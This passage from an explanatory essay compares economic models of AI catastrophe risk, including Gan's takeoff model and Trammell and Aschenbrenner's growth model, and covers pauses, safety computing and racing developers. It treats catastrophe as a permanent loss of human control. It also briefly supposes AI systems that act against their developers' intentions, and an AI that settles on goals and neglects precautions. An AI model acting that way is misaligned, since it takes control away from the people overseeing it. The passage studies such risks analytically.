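The rates will also change. If the safety tax peaks while developers are still doing the research, safety may fall behind for a while and then pull ahead. Suppose it is behind by 0.1 for five years and ahead by 0.1 after that. The all-time cumulative risk is 37%, about twice what it would be without the delay. If safety is behind for ten years, the risk is 59%. In that case, more than half of the total hazard comes after safety pulls ahead, because by then the hazard has reached 5.4% a year and takes time to come down.

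Finally, the formula counts only catastrophes. Smaller accidents may make people more careful. The incidents of 2026, for example, led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their training. A world with frequent small accidents might therefore lower its hazard sooner than one in which the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

### Safety research as a stock of knowledge

In the simple formula, the rate at which safety lowers the hazard is an assumption. In the model of racing laboratories described earlier, Gan calculates that rate from the amount of safety research. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task.

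At full speed it takes 18 months. A developer puts half of its computing into capability research, 5% into safety research and the rest into serving customers.

Most of Gan's figures come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and estimates a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed. That estimate is a judgement in a worked example, so Gan also tries 25%. Catastrophe here means a permanent loss of human control over AI, so the model doesn't cover people misusing AI.

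The danger comes from two sources. *State hazard* is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use. It builds up month by month, because the system has more chances to act against its developer's intentions. *Step hazard* is the danger of training a more capable system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how much capability the developer adds. Safety knowledge reduces both:

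hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the state hazard, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability, speed is how fast capability grows, and *S* is the knowledge that safety research has built up. Both *h* and *k* rise as systems become more capable. Every 0.69 added to *S* halves the hazard of all later systems.

Going more slowly adds state hazard because the developer spends more months at each capability level. It doesn't change the step hazard by itself, because the developer still adds the same amount of capability in the end. The benefit is that safety researchers know more by the time each new level arrives.

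In Gan's calibration, a developer that spends 5% of its computing on safety adds 0.086 to *S* each month. A year of research adds about 1.03, which cuts the hazard of every later system to 0.36 of what it would have been, and two years would cut it to 0.13. Gan chose the rate so that a year's pause at the start, with safety research continuing, lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. The 40% is also a judgement by the AI Futures Project, which originally applied it to a system of government limits on risk.

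In the simple formula, *s* is about 1 a year, which is very fast. But capability pushes the hazard up much faster. The state hazard rises about 250-fold during those 18 months, from 0.00235 to 0.60 a month, even after accounting for safety research. Three-quarters of the total hazard comes in the last three months.

### How much extra safety research buys

Gan then raises safety research from 5% to 25% of every developer's computing. Half of the learning happens without dedicated computing, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so five times as much safety computing produces knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast.

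Under Gan's formulas, the risk would fall from 75% to about 46% if the developers kept to the same schedule. But they also race harder and raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing, which leaves nothing for customers, so the risk falls only to 53.6%. More productive safety research has a similar effect. When each month of research adds 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall to 63% at the old speed, but developers speed up and it ends at 66%.

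A common rule that set every developer's speed would reduce the risk much more. It would bring the risk down to 4.1% with 25% of computing used for safety and to 5.8% with only 5%, so nearly all of the reduction comes from going slowly.

In the 5% case, capability research shrinks to 0.06% of computing and the takeoff takes 69 months instead of 18. Limiting the delay to 12 months would leave a risk of 47%. Companies seem unlikely to accept the slower takeoff, and countries seem even less likely to accept it while a rival kept working.

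Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* examines a less costly approach, in which a single regulated developer takes the extra computing for safety research from its customers. Doing more of the research early lowers the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the milder case, without delaying any capability. Customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff. Early research helps most because the knowledge protects every later system. The calculation doesn't include rivals, so the developer has no incentive to speed up.

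All these results depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), halving that figure raises the risk at full speed from 75% to 94%. A developer that has to hold the hazard below about 4.9% a month finishes 12 months late if research is as productive as Gan assumes, 33 months late if it is half as productive, and 76 months late if it is a quarter as productive. A regulator would have to choose the limit before knowing how productive the research is.

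### Does the danger end?

Gan adds up the hazard only until the takeoff ends, which in effect assumes that the danger then disappears. The reason is that a highly capable AI that people still control could help align its successors. This assumption makes a very large difference to the total risk.

At the end of a full-speed takeoff, the state hazard is 0.60 a month. If the danger continued and safety research went on at its usual rate, the chance of a catastrophe in the following month alone would be about 44%. If the developer instead stopped all other work and put every chip into safety research, knowledge would grow by about 0.24 a month. The remaining total hazard would then be 0.60/0.24, or about 2.5, which makes a catastrophe about 92% likely. In the milder case, which starts from a 25% risk, the same calculation gives 41%.

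So if Gan's other numbers are roughly right, the world gets through this period only if the capable AI quickly solves most of the remaining problem. If it solves only part of it, the questions about *g* and *s* matter again, and the hazard starts much higher.

The timing of a pause matters even when safety research achieves nothing. Gan tested this case with the full-speed risk held at 75%. A 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff still lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points, because the paused system isn't very dangerous yet and computing power keeps growing, so the developer later gets through the dangerous levels faster. The same pause in month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 points, because the world spends an extra year with a much more dangerous system.

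### A richer world that pays for more safety

In Gan's model, developers divide a growing supply of computing over a few months or years. Over a longer period, people may become rich enough to pay for much more safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show how this could bring the hazard down even if technology keeps becoming more dangerous. They consider all human-made existential risks, not just those from AI.

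In their main model, a planner decides each year how much of what society could consume to give up for safety:

hazard = constant × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

*A* is the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume, and *x* is the share they do consume. *α* and *β* measure how strongly the hazard responds to *A* and *x*, respectively. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that *β* is larger than *α*. Society can then lower the hazard without making anyone poorer, by keeping consumption the same and spending all the gains from new technology on safety.

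A poor society consumes everything, and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, another television or holiday matters less to them and they value their lives and future more, so they give up a growing share of consumption for safety. The hazard then peaks and falls. Economists call a similar pattern for pollution a Kuznets curve.

Everything then depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a *γ* of 1.5, an extra dollar is worth about a third as much to someone whose consumption has doubled. If *γ* is above 1, the hazard eventually falls at a steady rate and the total is finite. The long-run rate is:

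(*β* − *α*)(*γ* − 1)/(*β* + *γ* − 1) × growth rate of technology

If *γ* is exactly 1, the hazard falls roughly as 1/*t*, which is too slow to keep the total hazard finite. Over a human timescale, the difference between a finite and an infinite total can be small. If the hazard starts at 2% a year and falls as 1/(1 + *t*), the cumulative risk after 1,000 years is only 13%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example uses a *γ* of 1.5, an *α* of 1, a *β* of 2 and technology that grows at 2% a year. They set today's hazard at about 0.1% a year. It rises for about another 25 years and then declines, in the long run by only 0.4% a year. Because safety's lead is so narrow, the chance of a catastrophe at some point is 35%, even though the hazard never gets far above 0.1% a year.

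Safety never becomes cheap in this example. In the long run, consumption grows by 0.8% a year while technology grows by 2%, so the share of potential consumption that people actually consume halves about every 58 years. The hazard can therefore fall even while the safety tax rises, as long as people are rich enough and willing to pay it.

### Would a richer society really pay?

The planner in this model weighs costs and benefits for the whole of society, but AI developers compete with one another. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's early work, one commenter objected that the fear of falling behind a rival can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich a society becomes. The developers in Gan's model behave this way. They have plenty of computing, and when a rule makes them use more for safety, they take computing from their customers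 to go faster.

Actual spending on existential safety also seems low. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of about $100m a year in 2020. They think the true figure is probably much higher, because the estimate leaves out spending that also serves other purposes and what people lose through regulation. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend much less on these risks than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify.

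*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises a different problem. An AI that runs the economy might settle on its goals before anyone realises that rising consumption adds to the danger. It could then underestimate the risk and fail to take precautions, however rich the economy became.

Aschenbrenner's original *Existential Risk and Growth* found that even a wise planner may be unable to avert a catastrophe if the risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and further research brings rapidly diminishing returns. The second condition resembles the worry that safety problems will keep getting more expensive as AI systems improve.

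### Should the world speed up or slow down?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster growth usually lowers the cumulative risk, because society spends less time at each dangerous level and sooner becomes rich enough to be careful. In their example, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) states in its newer abstract that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and possibly high.

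This result is about state hazard and technology as a whole. If the danger comes from each new step, as with Gan's step hazard, moving faster along the same path may not reduce the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that it can then raise or lower the risk, depending partly on whether taking several risky steps at once is more dangerous than taking them one at a time. Stopping altogether would be safest if all the danger came from new steps, but if dangerous systems already exist, stopping leaves the world exposed to them forever.

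Their own counterexample is closer to the question of cheap safety. They let technology grow as (1 + *t*)^*k*, while safety measures reduce the hazard by a factor of (1 + *t*)² however fast technology grows. Starting from a hazard of 2% a year, a *k* of 0.5 gives a total risk of about 4% over all time. Speeding technology up to a *k* of 1.5 gives 22% over the first 50 years and makes a catastrophe eventually certain, because safety doesn't speed up with it.

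In Gan's model, safety knowledge also builds up with calendar time, which is why slowing down can help so much. Some safety work does seem to progress this way. Hospitals take months to install patches, and experiments in which a failure takes days to appear can't finish much sooner just because the economy is growing. Other work, such as the automated search for training methods, could speed up along with capability. Faster AI progress is more likely to lower the total risk if most of the remaining safety work is of this second kind.

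The two models also differ on when to spend on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner spends nothing until around 2049, which they admit may be unappealing and which results from the simple form of their hazard. Gan's regulated developer does more of its safety research early, because what it learns each month makes all later months safer. The second schedule looks better for AI, because if three-quarters of the danger does arrive within three months, a society that waits until it feels rich enough to fund safety research will have almost no time left to do any.
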